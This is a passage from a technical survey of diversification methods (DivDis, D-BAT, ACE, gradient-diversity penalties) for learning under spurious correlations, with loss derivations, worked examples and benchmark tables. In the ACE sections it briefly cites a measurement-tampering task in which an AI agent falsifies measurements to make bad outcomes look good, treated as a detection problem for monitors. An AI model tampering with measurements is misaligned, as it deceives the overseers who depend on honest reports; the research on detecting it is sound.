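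$$\mathcal{A}_x(h_1, h_2) = -\ln\!\left(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\right).$$

Here $p_i^{(y)}$ is the probability that $h_i$ assigns to label $y$ on input $x$. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two predictors would give different labels if each sampled its label from its own probabilities.

Replacing the requirement with a loss makes "not $a$" a possible solution again. Suppose both heads are 99% confident in all their answers. The agreement loss is then 3.92 on an input where they agree and 0.02 where they disagree. It averages 1.97 if head 2 computes $b$ and 0.02 if it computes "not $a$". Only the classification loss on the source labels is lower for $b$, at 0.01 against 4.61 for "not $a$".

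The weight $\alpha$ decides which consideration wins. Take head 1 to be certain of its answers, and let $q$ be the probability that head 2 gives to the correct label on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. These inputs make up all of the source data and half of the target data, so the part of the loss that depends on $q$ is

$$-\ln q - \frac{\alpha}{2} \ln (1 - q),$$

and its minimum is at $q = 1/(1 + \alpha/2)$. On $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ no source label interferes, and head 2 learns to answer as $b$ does. With $\alpha = 0.1$, head 2 is $b$ with 95% confidence on the source inputs. With $\alpha = 1$ it is still $b$, but its confidence on those inputs drops to 67%. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 2, it gets every source label wrong and has become "not $a$". If the target data contained only $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, this conflict would vanish, and Pagliardini and colleagues prove that in that case the second predictor learns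 $b$.

In their experiments the best $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to $10^{-6}$, with $10^{-4}$ for Waterbirds and $10^{-6}$ for the tumour images of Camelyon17. They observed that $\alpha$ had to be small when the target data were close to the source data, which is consistent with the calculation above. Larger networks also needed smaller values, but for a different reason. The calculation assumes that $(0,0)$ inputs from the source and target data are indistinguishable. Real source and target pictures often differ in lighting, camera or other incidental properties, and a large network can learn to recognise which collection a picture came from. It can then give the correct label on source pictures and the opposite of head 1's answer on target pictures, which brings both losses close to zero without using $b$. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two collections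 apart is easier than learning a new feature.

DivDis is better protected against this failure because a head that computes "not $a$" on the target pictures has a mutual information of 0.69 with head 1, even if it fits every source label.

### Why D-BAT trains its members one at a time

D-BAT trains the first predictor in the standard way and freezes it. It then trains each new predictor from random weights to disagree with the earlier ones, averaging the agreement loss over all of them. When there are more than two labels, it reduces them to two for each input: the label that the new predictor currently ranks highest, and all the others combined.

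The formula also allows all members to be trained at once, but Pagliardini and colleagues found this unstable and prone to producing needlessly complicated predictors. The two-feature example suggests why. The predictors "$a$ and $b$" and "$a$ or $b$" both fit the source data and disagree on exactly $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, just as the predictors $a$ and $b$ do. Both pairs therefore have the same joint loss, so minimizing it does not favour the two clean features. If head 1 is already fixed at $a$, however, the best partner that fits the source data is $b$.

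Simultaneous training can also miss the solution that standard training would have found. Pagliardini and colleagues want to keep that solution because nobody knows in advance which features are spurious, so the simplest predictor may be the intended one.

Each member in the sequence is a separate network with its own training run, so the compute needed grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble. Finding good settings and training the networks on Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and a third image collection, Office-Home, took about two weeks on a V100 graphics processor.

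Training the predictors in sequence also relies on the first one learning a single feature cleanly, so D-BAT benefits from the strong simplicity bias that caused the original problem. If $a$ and $b$ are equally easy and the first network weights them equally, it outputs a probability of 50% on $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The expression inside the logarithm is then one half whatever the second network answers, so the loss provides no gradient for training the second network on these inputs. Daniels and colleagues make a general version of this criticism and report that D-BAT did poorly on datasets where neither feature was much simpler than the other.

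### ACE: disagreement on the most promising inputs

ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, leaves most of the target data alone. Daniels and colleagues start from the fact that even an ordinary ensemble has small differences between its members. They look for the target inputs where these differences are largest and train the heads to disagree confidently there. The experimenter sets a lower bound $\bar r$ on the mix rate, the share of target inputs on which the hypotheses disagree. With two heads, each training step goes as follows:

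1. Compute both heads' classification loss on a batch of source examples.
2. For every input in a target batch, compute the probability that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, which is $p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)}$. Do the same for the reverse pair of answers.
3. For each of the two pairs, select the $k$ inputs with the highest probability, where $k$ is half of $\bar r$ times the batch size, rounded down.
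4. Treat the pair of answers as if it were the correct labelling of the selected inputs. Labels that an algorithm assigns in this way are called pseudo-labels.
5. Update the network on the source loss plus the loss on the pseudo-labels, then select afresh from the next batch.

With $\ell(y \mid x, \theta_j)$ as the classification loss of head $j$ for label $y$, the target loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in \text{Top}(0,1)} \big[\ell(0 \mid x, \theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x, \theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in \text{Top}(1,0)} \big[\ell(1 \mid x, \theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x, \theta_2)\big].$$

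A small difference between the heads can grow under this rule. Suppose both heads start close to $a$, but $b$ has a slight influence on head 2. On an input $(1,0)$, head 1 might give label 1 a probability of 95%, while head 2 gives it 90%. The chance that head 1 answers 1 and head 2 answers 0 is $0.95 \times 0.10$, or 9.5%. On an input $(1,1)$, where both heads are 99% confident of label 1, that chance is about 1%. ACE therefore selects the $(1,0)$ inputs and trains head 2 to answer 0 on them, which strengthens the influence of $b$. If the two heads differ only through noise unrelated to $b$, the same rule amplifies the noise.

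Wrong pseudo-labels are most likely early on, when the ranking is least reliable. Daniels and colleagues therefore raise the bound gradually. After $t$ of $\mathcal{T}$ steps in the schedule, it is

$$\bar r_t = \min\!\left(\frac{t}{\mathcal{T}}\,\bar r,\; \bar r\right),$$

which starts at zero and rises after each pass through the data. The schedule helped substantially when they had set $\bar r$ to 0.5 and the true mix rate was low. With $\bar r$ at 0.1, the gain was modest.

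A bound of 0.5 is correct for the two-feature example, but it would still cause errors in small batches. With 64 target inputs, ACE selects 16 for each pair of answers. A batch contains 16 inputs of the kind $(0,1)$ on average, but nearly half of all batches contain fewer. ACE then makes up the 16 with inputs on which $a$ and $b$ agree, and trains the heads to disagree on those too. With a bound of 0.1, ACE selects only three inputs per pair, so a shortage is very unlikely.

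The table below gives the losses of all three methods when head 1 computes $a$. The D-BAT and ACE figures assume 99% confidence in every answer, and the DivDis figures assume certainty. The ACE figures also assume that each batch has enough inputs of both kinds.

| Function computed by head 2 | Correct source labels | DivDis: mutual information | DivDis: label proportions | D-BAT: agreement | ACE: pseudo-labels |
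|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | all | 0.69 | 0 | 3.92 | 9.23 |
| $b$ | all | 0 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 |
| $a$ or $b$ | all | 0.22 | 0.13 | 2.95 | 4.64 |
| $a$ and $b$ | all | 0.22 | 0.13 | 2.95 | 4.64 |
| not $a$ | none | 0.69 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| always 1 | half | 0 | 0.69 | 1.97 | 4.64 |

Among the functions that fit the source data, $b$ has the lowest loss under every method. DivDis penalises "not $a$", D-BAT rewards it, and ACE treats it the same as $b$, because disagreement beyond the required share doesn't change the ACE loss. ACE heads can therefore learn the same shortcut as D-BAT heads, although the ACE loss doesn't encourage them to disagree on every target input. Daniels and colleagues list this as a limitation of ACE, noting that heads can disagree based on unrelated features as long as they still do well on the source data.

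Splitting the selection equally between the two pairs of answers assumes that both kinds of disagreement are about equally common. In the version of MultiNLI that Daniels and colleagues used, the two kinds made up 3% and 47% of the target data. For such cases they rank all combinations of an input and a pair of answers in one list and take the top of that list. This variant did better on the unbalanced datasets and worse on the balanced ones, so a practitioner needs some idea of the balance beforehand. Unlike the original loss, it also fails to penalise the pair of heads "$a$ and $b$" and "$a$ or $b$", which disagree in only one direction because the first never answers 1 when the second answers 0.

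Sometimes the experimenter knows that only one kind of disagreement can occur. In one task, an AI agent may falsify measurements to make a bad outcome look good, but never the reverse, so Daniels and colleagues dropped the pair of predictions for the reverse case from the loss.

The number of possible disagreeing combinations grows quickly with the number of heads: two heads have two such combinations and four heads have 14. All the ACE experiments used two heads.

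### The advantages claimed for ACE

Daniels and colleagues claim that ACE places decision boundaries in regions that contain few inputs. A head that gives a selected input a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on it, and the loss approaches zero only as the head becomes certain. Training therefore moves the boundary away from the selected inputs. DivDis has no comparable penalty for uncertainty on target inputs. A head that outputs 50% on every target input has zero mutual information with any other head and, if the labels are balanced, no label-proportion loss. In the two-feature example, the source labels prevent this because half of the target inputs look like source inputs. A network that can tell source inputs from target inputs could still output 50% on every target input.

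A sparse region is a better place for the boundary of some concepts than of others. Few animals lie halfway between a cow and a camel, so a boundary through the gap is probably close to the intended one. The CelebA-CC label for a slightly open mouth, however, has many borderline cases. Daniels and colleagues appeal here to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that human concepts follow divisions already present in the world, but they do not test it separately.

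The ACE paper also claims that the heads can train together without the instability that led D-BAT to train its predictors one at a time. The pseudo-labels are fixed within a training step, so each head has a definite target on the selected inputs. The heads can share one network, and each step should take about as much compute as in DivDis.

The most useful claim in practice may be that ACE allows model selection without target labels. Model selection includes choosing when to stop training and how heavily to weight the disagreement loss. Accuracy on held-out source data is a poor basis for these choices when background and label are completely correlated, because a classifier that uses only the background scores perfectly. Daniels and colleagues instead use the total loss on held-out source and target inputs, with both parts weighted equally. For ACE, they found an almost perfect correlation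 between this total and test accuracy. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate.

Lee and colleagues argued that held-out source data are enough for tuning DivDis, based on experiments with the ordinary Waterbirds set and CelebA. Ordinary Waterbirds has some birds on the wrong background, which may be why source accuracy was informative there. Daniels and colleagues found that under complete correlations, source loss was a good guide to D-BAT's performance but uninformative about DivDis's. Their own criterion doesn't require target labels, but it needs a value for $\bar r$, so the user must assume how often the hypotheses disagree.

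### Objectives from 2025 and 2026

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, examine whether losses like D-BAT's achieve what they are meant to achieve. They put several methods into one form. For D-BAT, the quantity to maximise over predictors $f$ is

$$d_\alpha(f) = \alpha \Pr_T[f(x) \ne h_1(x)] - \Pr_S[f(x) \ne y],$$

the weighted share of target inputs on which $f$ differs from the first predictor, minus its error rate on the source data. These shares change in jumps, so gradient descent needs a smooth substitute. Marchant and colleagues prove that the substitutes in two related methods are inconsistent: a predictor can come arbitrarily close to the best value of the substitute without coming close to the best value of $d_\alpha$. They prove no such result for D-BAT and say only that its loss has no guarantee. They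 also propose a new disagreement loss that does have one when combined with cross-entropy. In tests on bounding a model's error, it reached larger values of $d_\alpha$ than earlier losses in almost 80% of the scenarios.

A better substitute for $d_\alpha$ would not remove the problem of "not $a$", because the problem comes from $d_\alpha$ itself. In the two-feature example, $d_\alpha$ equals $\alpha/2$ for $b$ and $\alpha - 1$ for "not $a$", so "not $a$" has the higher value once $\alpha$ exceeds 2. D-BAT's loss switches from $b$ to "not $a$" at the same value of $\alpha$, so it is a faithful substitute in this case.

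Other recent work applies disagreement to an already trained model. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to new conditions using only the unlabelled inputs it receives, typically by making the model's predictions more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, show that this procedure is also underspecified. Five runs of one adaptation method that differed only in random seed ended with almost the same average uncertainty, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

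Their remedy is to adapt several copies of the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, and keep everything else frozen. In one version, the loss for $K$ copies with predictions $p_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i H(p_i) - \frac{\lambda}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, p_j),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. The last term rewards copies for differing on each input, as D-BAT does. This loss contains no source labels, so nothing in it opposes "not $a$". The protection comes from the frozen layers and from starting every copy at the same trained model. Shamsi and colleagues also tried a version based on the gradients of the loss with respect to the input, which stabilised adaptation more than the others. They average the copies' predictions and never choose one, so they need no labels for selection, but a bad copy still affects the result.

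Two further methods use disagreement as a warning signal for unfamiliar inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses aerial and satellite images. It blurs each training image with a probability of 30%, which avoids the need to collect target data. All heads learn the correct labels on the clean images, while a second loss term encourages their predictions to differ on the blurred ones. The network can easily tell blurred images from clean ones. This would be a serious flaw if the goal were to find the intended hypothesis, but it matters much less for a warning signal, because the heads are supposed to disagree on images that look unusual.

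*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses a similar idea in reinforcement learning, training ensemble members to differ from one fixed reference function at chosen points near the edge of the training data. The reference function resembles D-BAT's frozen first predictor, but the training objective has no term that makes the members differ from one another.

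| Method | Assumption about the inputs used for disagreement | What it trains | Main cost | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | The hypotheses' answers are independent | Heads on a shared network, together | About two standard steps per step, and batches large enough to estimate mutual information | Keep one head |
| D-BAT | The hypotheses disagree on nearly all inputs, or $\alpha$ is small | Separate networks, in sequence | One training run per member | Keep one or average |
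| ACE | The hypotheses disagree on at least a share $\bar r$ | Heads on a shared network, together | Similar to DivDis, plus the choice of $\bar r$ | Keep one head or measure uncertainty |
| Marchant and colleagues | As for D-BAT | One predictor against a fixed reference | One additional predictor | Bound errors, detect harmful shifts |
| Shamsi and colleagues | Several confident adaptations exist | Copies of the normalisation layers | Several adaptations for each batch received | Average |
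| *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* | Blurred images can stand in for unfamiliar ones | Heads on a pretrained network | No extra data | Detect unfamiliar images |
| *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* | Points near the edge of the training data can stand in for unfamiliar conditions | An ensemble against a fixed reference | A reference function and several members | Detect unfamiliar conditions |

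## How often the predictors should disagree

In the two-feature example, $a$ and $b$ disagreed on half of the target inputs. Changing that share affects DivDis, D-BAT and ACE differently, so target data that work well for one method can lead another to learn the wrong function.

### Mix rate and spurious ratio

Daniels and colleagues define the mix rate for a set of hypotheses $C_1, \dots, C_F$ as the probability that at least two of them differ on a target input. For two hypotheses with answers 0 and 1, this is

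$$r = \Pr_T[C_1(x) \ne C_2(x)] = r_{01} + r_{10},$$

where $r_{01}$ is the share of target inputs on which $C_1$ answers 0 and $C_2$ answers 1, and $r_{10}$ is the share with the reverse.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a spurious ratio, which is the share of inputs on which a spurious hypothesis agrees with the intended one. For two hypotheses, this ratio equals $1 - r$, and all the paper's results appear below as mix rates. The "mix ratio" that Lee and colleagues use is different because it describes the source data. It runs from 0 for a complete correlation to 1 for source data distributed like the target data.

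With more than two hypotheses, the mix rate is higher than the rate at which the average pair disagrees. Three hypotheses choosing between two answers can only split two against one, so one of the three pairs still agrees on each contested input. Even at a mix rate of 1, the average pair disagrees on two thirds of the inputs.

### The rate that each loss assumes

Daniels and colleagues call a loss proper if the correct set of hypotheses minimizes it. Under a complete correlation, the correct pair fits every source label at any mix rate, so only the target part of the loss matters. They prove one proposition for each method, all for two hypotheses.

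The DivDis loss is proper only at a single mix rate. Mutual information is never negative and some pairs bring it to zero, so the correct pair attains the minimum only if its answers are independent. Let $q_i^y$ be the share of target inputs on which hypothesis $i$ answers $y$. Independent answers differ at the rate

$$r^* = q_1^0 q_2^1 + q_1^1 q_2^0.$$

Conversely, if answers are 0 or 1, two hypotheses that disagree at a rate of exactly $r^*$ must be independent, because these shares and the mix rate together determine how often each pair of answers occurs. If both hypotheses give each answer half the time, $r^*$ is 0.5.

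When the answers are unbalanced, $r^*$ can differ noticeably from 0.5. Daniels and colleagues calculated it for their version of CelebA-CC, in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature. Changing the mix rate changed the proportions of the answers, and therefore $r^*$. At a mix rate of 0.5, independence would have required an $r^*$ of 0.59. The mix rate and $r^*$ were equal at 0.75.

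D-BAT's loss reaches zero only if the two predictors are certain to differ on every input, so it is proper only at a mix rate of 1.

ACE's loss is proper if and only if the assumed lower bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than the true rate, that is, $\bar r_{01} \le r_{01}$ and $\bar r_{10} \le r_{10}$. If the target data contain enough inputs of each kind, the correct pair of predictors ranks those inputs highest. Its answers then match all the pseudo-labels, and the loss is zero. If the data contain too few, ACE must fill its selection with other inputs, whose pseudo-labels contradict a correct answer.

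The two bounds must hold separately. An overall bound of 0.1, split equally, requires at least 5% of the target inputs to be of each kind. The MultiNLI data have only 3% of one kind, so they violate this requirement even though their overall mix rate is 0.5. This is why the single ranking was necessary for them.

They caution that a proper loss is necessary but not sufficient for finding the correct pair. Standard training is trivially proper because the correct pair has zero source loss, but two copies of the background rule also have zero source loss. Similarly, a very low ACE bound holds for almost any target data but lets the heads agree on nearly everything.

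### The two-feature example at a mix rate of 0.1

Suppose that $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each make up 45% of the target data, and $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ each make up 5%. The mutual information between $a$ and $b$ is then

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

DivDis therefore penalises the correct pair, by 3.7 when the mutual information has a weight of 10. A head that outputs 50% on every input has learned nothing, but it has no mutual information with $a$ and a source loss of 0.69, so its DivDis loss is lower than that of $b$.

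Training may not end there. If head 1 is certain of $a$ and source inputs can't be distinguished from target inputs, the best compromise for head 2 is to favour the same answers as $b$, but with only 61% confidence where $a$ and $b$ agree. A network that can distinguish source from target inputs can reach a worse solution, in which it remains fully confident and brings the mutual information to zero by answering wrongly on another 40% of the target inputs.

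The table shows the target loss of the correct pair at five mix rates. The assumptions about confidence are the same as before, and both kinds of disagreement are equally common.

| Mix rate | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT: agreement | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 2.95 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
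| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 does worst at a mix rate of 0.1 because $a$ and $b$ agree on four fifths of the inputs it selects.

Training can succeed even when the correct pair has a high loss. In this example, D-BAT's second predictor matches $b$ until the weight $\alpha$ exceeds $1/(1-r)$, then becomes "not $a$". This threshold is 2 at a mix rate of 0.5 and about 1.1 at a mix rate of 0.1. With a small $\alpha$, D-BAT can therefore find the intended function at mix rates for which its loss is not proper.

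### A linear classifier on a plane

Pagliardini and colleagues compared the two losses on the plane at a mix rate of 1, and Benoit and colleagues worked out how the second predictor changes with the rate in that setting. The inputs lie in a square centred on the origin, and each hypothesis is a straight boundary through the origin. The intended boundary is vertical and the spurious one is horizontal. The source data again cover the two quadrants where these boundaries agree. Benoit and colleagues assume that the first predictor has learned the horizontal boundary. They train the DivDis predictors one at a time, as D-BAT does, so that only the losses differ.

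Their proposition covers mix rates from 0.5 to 1:

- At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT finds the vertical boundary. Sequential DivDis finds the diagonal.
- At a mix rate of 0.5, sequential DivDis finds the vertical boundary. D-BAT finds the horizontal boundary with its labels reversed, and so gets the source data wrong.

The argument for DivDis is geometric. Its second predictor must fit the source labels and disagree with the first on exactly half of the unlabelled points. When all of these points lie in the two contested quadrants, the boundary has to cut those quadrants in half. As points from the other two quadrants join them, it rotates towards the vertical, and its angle to the horizontal is

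$$\beta = 90^\circ - \arctan\frac{2r-1}{r}.$$

At a mix rate of 0.75, this gives about 56 degrees. On test points spread evenly over the square, that boundary would label 83% correctly, compared with 75% for the diagonal.

The argument for D-BAT assumes predictors that are always certain. If such predictors agree on even one target point, the loss is infinite, so in theory D-BAT jumps to the reversed boundary as soon as the mix rate falls below 1, whatever $\alpha$ is. With ordinary probabilities, the jump requires a large enough $\alpha$, as Benoit and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments, the boundary rotated gradually. They got similar results when they replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network. With the network, D-BAT misclassified source points at mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5, while sequential DivDis kept fitting them.

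### Changing the rate in image data

Benoit and colleagues tested this on MNIST-CIFAR images by varying how often the target data reversed the source pairing of digits and vehicles. They measured accuracy at recognising the vehicle on separate images with a mix rate of 0.5. They scored only the best predictor, so mistakes in choosing between predictors could not affect the result.

D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other rates. Both methods approached chance as the mix rate approached zero. No method could avoid this, because the digit and the vehicle then indicate the same label on every target image. The same pattern appeared when pictures of clothing replaced the vehicles.

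An unsuitable $\alpha$ could have caused part of the drop. The main runs used $\alpha = 5$ for D-BAT, which in the two-feature example is large enough to produce "not $a$" at any mix rate below 0.8. Benoit and colleagues therefore also chose the best $\alpha$ for each mix rate, using labelled validation images with a mix rate of 0.5. The pattern remained, and larger values of $\alpha$ generally gave better accuracy. A small $\alpha$ avoids reversed answers, but it presumably also has little effect on the second network's use of the digit. Training more predictors did not make up for the lost accuracy either.

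The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, again with hair colour and gender.

| Mix rate of the target data | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method lost less than two points of average accuracy when it moved to the mix rate that worked best for the other, and DivDis matched D-BAT even at a mix rate of 1. Average accuracy can hide a large drop in one group, however. Benoit and colleagues also tried only three rates on this dataset, so they could not have detected an optimum at 0.75, the rate at which Daniels and colleagues calculate that the two answers are independent. The 30-point drop is therefore good evidence about paired images but a poor estimate of what to expect on photographs of faces.

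### ACE across six datasets

Daniels and colleagues compared DivDis, D-BAT and two versions of ACE, with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They used a version of the two-feature problem, two paired-image datasets, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a two-label version of MultiNLI-CC, with three random seeds for each configuration. Their main measure was the average accuracy on the intended and the spurious label, compared with standard training. A method scored well only if one head learned the intended rule and another learned the spurious one. They used test labels to match heads to rules.

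Averaged over the datasets, DivDis again did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. With a bound of 0.1, ACE beat every other method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it beat them at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates.

The higher bound fails for the reason given in the proposition. The decline with the lower bound shows why a proper loss is not sufficient. If the background rule and the animal rule differ on half of the pictures, a head can satisfy a bound of 0.1 by following the animal on a fifth of those pictures and the background on the rest, and ACE does not penalize this. The bound therefore has to be below the true rate but reasonably close to it.

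Two features of the experiment make the comparison less certain. ACE was tested in two versions, and getting its lead at both ends of the range requires knowing which bound to use. Daniels and colleagues also tuned each method's disagreement weight at the datasets' original mix rates, which were mostly close to 0.5, and kept that weight for the other rates, though they report that the best settings varied little in early trials. Their results for DivDis and D-BAT still agree with those of Benoit and colleagues, who were not promoting a method of their own.

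As an exception to the averages, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC across the range of mix rates. Setting the bound too high seems to do less harm on these datasets than on the artificial ones, at least when ACE ranks both kinds of disagreement together.

### Inferring the rate from validation loss

Daniels and colleagues propose trying several bounds. ACE averages its loss over the selected inputs, so selecting more of them does not automatically increase it. The loss on held-out data should stay about the same while the bound is below the true rate, then rise once the bound exceeds it, because some pseudo-labels will be wrong. In the two-feature example with a mix rate of 0.1, the correct pair has a target loss of 0.04 for any bound up to 0.1, and 4.64 for a bound of 0.2. The user then picks the highest bound before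 the loss rises.

One kind of disagreement can be rarer than the other, so the experimenters varied both the bound on total disagreement and the bound on the rarer kind across four image datasets. The loss gave a very strong signal on the two paired-image datasets and a moderately strong one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

The weaker signal on photographs matters because the user must decide how large an increase counts. Daniels and colleagues admit that they set their threshold ad hoc, knowing the true mix rate and the test accuracy, which a real user would not know. They also describe the threshold inconsistently, once as the 20th percentile of the validation losses and once as 20% of their range. These experiments don't show whether either rule works on a new dataset. The search also needs many training runs.

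ACE heads tend to disagree based on unrelated features, which could also make the signal unreliable. For example, if the heads can use a picture's brightness to disagree, the loss may stay low well beyond the true rate.

### Whether anyone could know the rate in advance

Researchers know the mix rate of a benchmark because they know both labels of every input. In the measurement-tampering task, for instance, about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake successes, and Daniels and colleagues used a bound of 0.1. Someone monitoring a real agent would not know how often it tampers.

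If standard training has produced the background rule, its error rate on a random sample of labelled target pictures estimates the mix rate between that rule and the intended one. With 100 labelled pictures and a true rate of 10%, the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. This requires more labels than the 16 that Lee and colleagues normally use to choose a head. Mistakes with other causes would also inflate the estimate.

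Without labels, a low mix rate is often the safer guess, since the background tends to remain a fairly good clue in ordinary use. Target data composed like the ordinary Waterbirds training set would have a mix rate of 5%, below even ACE's lower bound of 10%. Aligned AI, where two of ACE's developers work, designed an earlier benchmark called HappyFaces for such conditions. It uses pictures of smiling or unsmiling faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them, and methods are scored at mix rates from 0% to 30%. Aligned AI reported a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% for its own, then-unpublished method. A method can score 0.75 with little skill, because the face and the word match in half of the test pictures and guessing gets half of the others right.

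Benoit and colleagues suggest combining several disagreement losses according to an estimate of the mix rate, or collecting target data whose mix rate suits the chosen loss. A photographer could take equal numbers of cows and camels on grass and on sand, but only after someone had identified the background as the likely shortcut. Each rival rule also has its own mix rate with the intended rule. If every cow in the new pictures still wore an ear tag and no camel did, the mix rate would be 0.5 for the background and zero for the tag.

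## Diversity in features and heads on frozen pretrained networks

The losses of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE depend only on the predictors' answers, so they cannot separate an ear-tag classifier from one that recognises the animal if the two agree on every unlabelled picture. The two classifiers still depend on different parts of the picture. Some methods compare predictors by what they depend on, which requires no estimate of the mix rate. Many of these methods train only small classifiers on top of a frozen network, whose weights no longer change.

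### Different answers and different reasons

In the two-feature example, "not $a$" always disagrees with $a$ but uses the same feature, while $a$ and $b$ use different features but agree on the source data. Disagreement on the source data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two predictors to use different features.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give an example from a task in which models answer questions about photographs. Asked whether the man to the right of a hammer was wearing glasses, three models wrongly answered yes, each relying on a different part of the picture.

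### Penalising aligned gradients

A classifier's input gradient shows how much its output would change if each input value rose slightly. If a classifier relies on the background to identify an animal, its gradient has large entries for background pixels and small ones for the animal's pixels. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) train many classifiers in parallel and penalise them for having similar input gradients on the source examples.

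Let $h^k$ be the features of source example $k$, $\mathcal{R}(g_i)$ the training loss of classifier $i$, and $g_i^\star$ the score it gives to the label it ranks highest. The total loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} \sum_k \nabla_h g_i^\star(h^k) \cdot \nabla_h g_j^\star(h^k).$$

In the two-feature example, suppose a classifier that computes $a$ gives label 1 the score $a$ and label 0 the score $1-a$. On the input $(1,1)$ its top label is 1, and the gradient of that score is $(1,0)$. The gradient for $b$ is $(0,1)$, so the dot product of the two gradients is zero. "Not $a$" ranks label 0 highest on this input, with the score $a$, so its gradient is also $(1,0)$ and its dot product with the gradient for $a$ is 1. An exact copy of $a$ would give the same value, so the penalty treats a reversal like a copy, as the mutual information in DivDis does.

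No target data appear in this loss. Near a source example, a classifier's output is approximately

$$g_i(h) \approx g_i(h^k) + (h - h^k) \cdot \nabla_h g_i(h^k).$$

The source labels make the first term about equal for all classifiers. If their gradients differ, their predictions diverge as the input moves away from the source example. But the approximation holds only near that example, and a photograph of a cow in the desert may be far from any photograph of a cow on grass.

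### Results on the Collages images

Each picture in the Collages dataset joins four small images: a handwritten digit (from MNIST), a house number (SVHN), an item of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a vehicle (CIFAR-10). All four predict the label in the source data. In each of the four test sets, only one of the images still predicts the label, while the others vary at random. A classifier that relies on the digit alone scores close to 100% on one test set and 50% on the rest.

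The classifiers in these experiments took raw pixels as input, without a pretrained network. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier on each test set, in per cent. The upper bound comes from training on data in which only the relevant image predicts the label.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |
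| 32 classifiers, different seeds only | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| Gradient penalty, 8 classifiers | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| Gradient penalty, 32 classifiers | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| Gradient penalty, 96 classifiers | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |

Different seeds produced 32 versions of the digit rule, whereas the penalty led some classifiers to use each of the other images. No single classifier achieves the averages in the last column, because the best one usually differs between test sets, and identifying it required test labels. Teney and colleagues present these scores as what a perfect selection method could achieve. They also suggest that an expert could select a classifier by looking at its gradients, which show what part of the picture it uses. This could work even for the ear tag if the expert knows the tag is irrelevant.

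Training the classifiers one after another worked badly because each new classifier used another pixel of the digit rather than a different part of the picture. D-BAT also trains in sequence but avoids this failure, because a classifier that uses another pixel of the same digit would still agree with its predecessor on the target images.

The gains on photographs were smaller. In the Biased Activity Recognition dataset, the training pictures show six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test pictures show them elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. With frozen features from a ResNet-50 image network, training for diversity raised the accuracy of the best of 64 classifiers from 64.9% to 67.1%. Two ordinary regularisers that don't make classifiers differ each reached 67.0%, so this result is weak evidence for the value of diversity.

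### Restricting gradients to natural variation

A picture has so many pixels that classifiers can easily have gradients at right angles without learning different features. Suppose two pixels, $a_1$ and $a_2$, always have the same value. A classifier that uses only $a_1$ has the gradient $(1,0,0)$, and one that uses only $a_2$ has $(0,1,0)$. The penalty is zero, but the two classifiers agree on every picture that can occur.

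The 2022 follow-up addresses this by using unlabelled pictures to learn which variations occur naturally. It first restates the penalty in terms of independence. If small random noise is added to an input, the mutual information between the outputs of two classifiers is

$$-\tfrac12 \ln\left(1 - \cos^2\theta\right),$$

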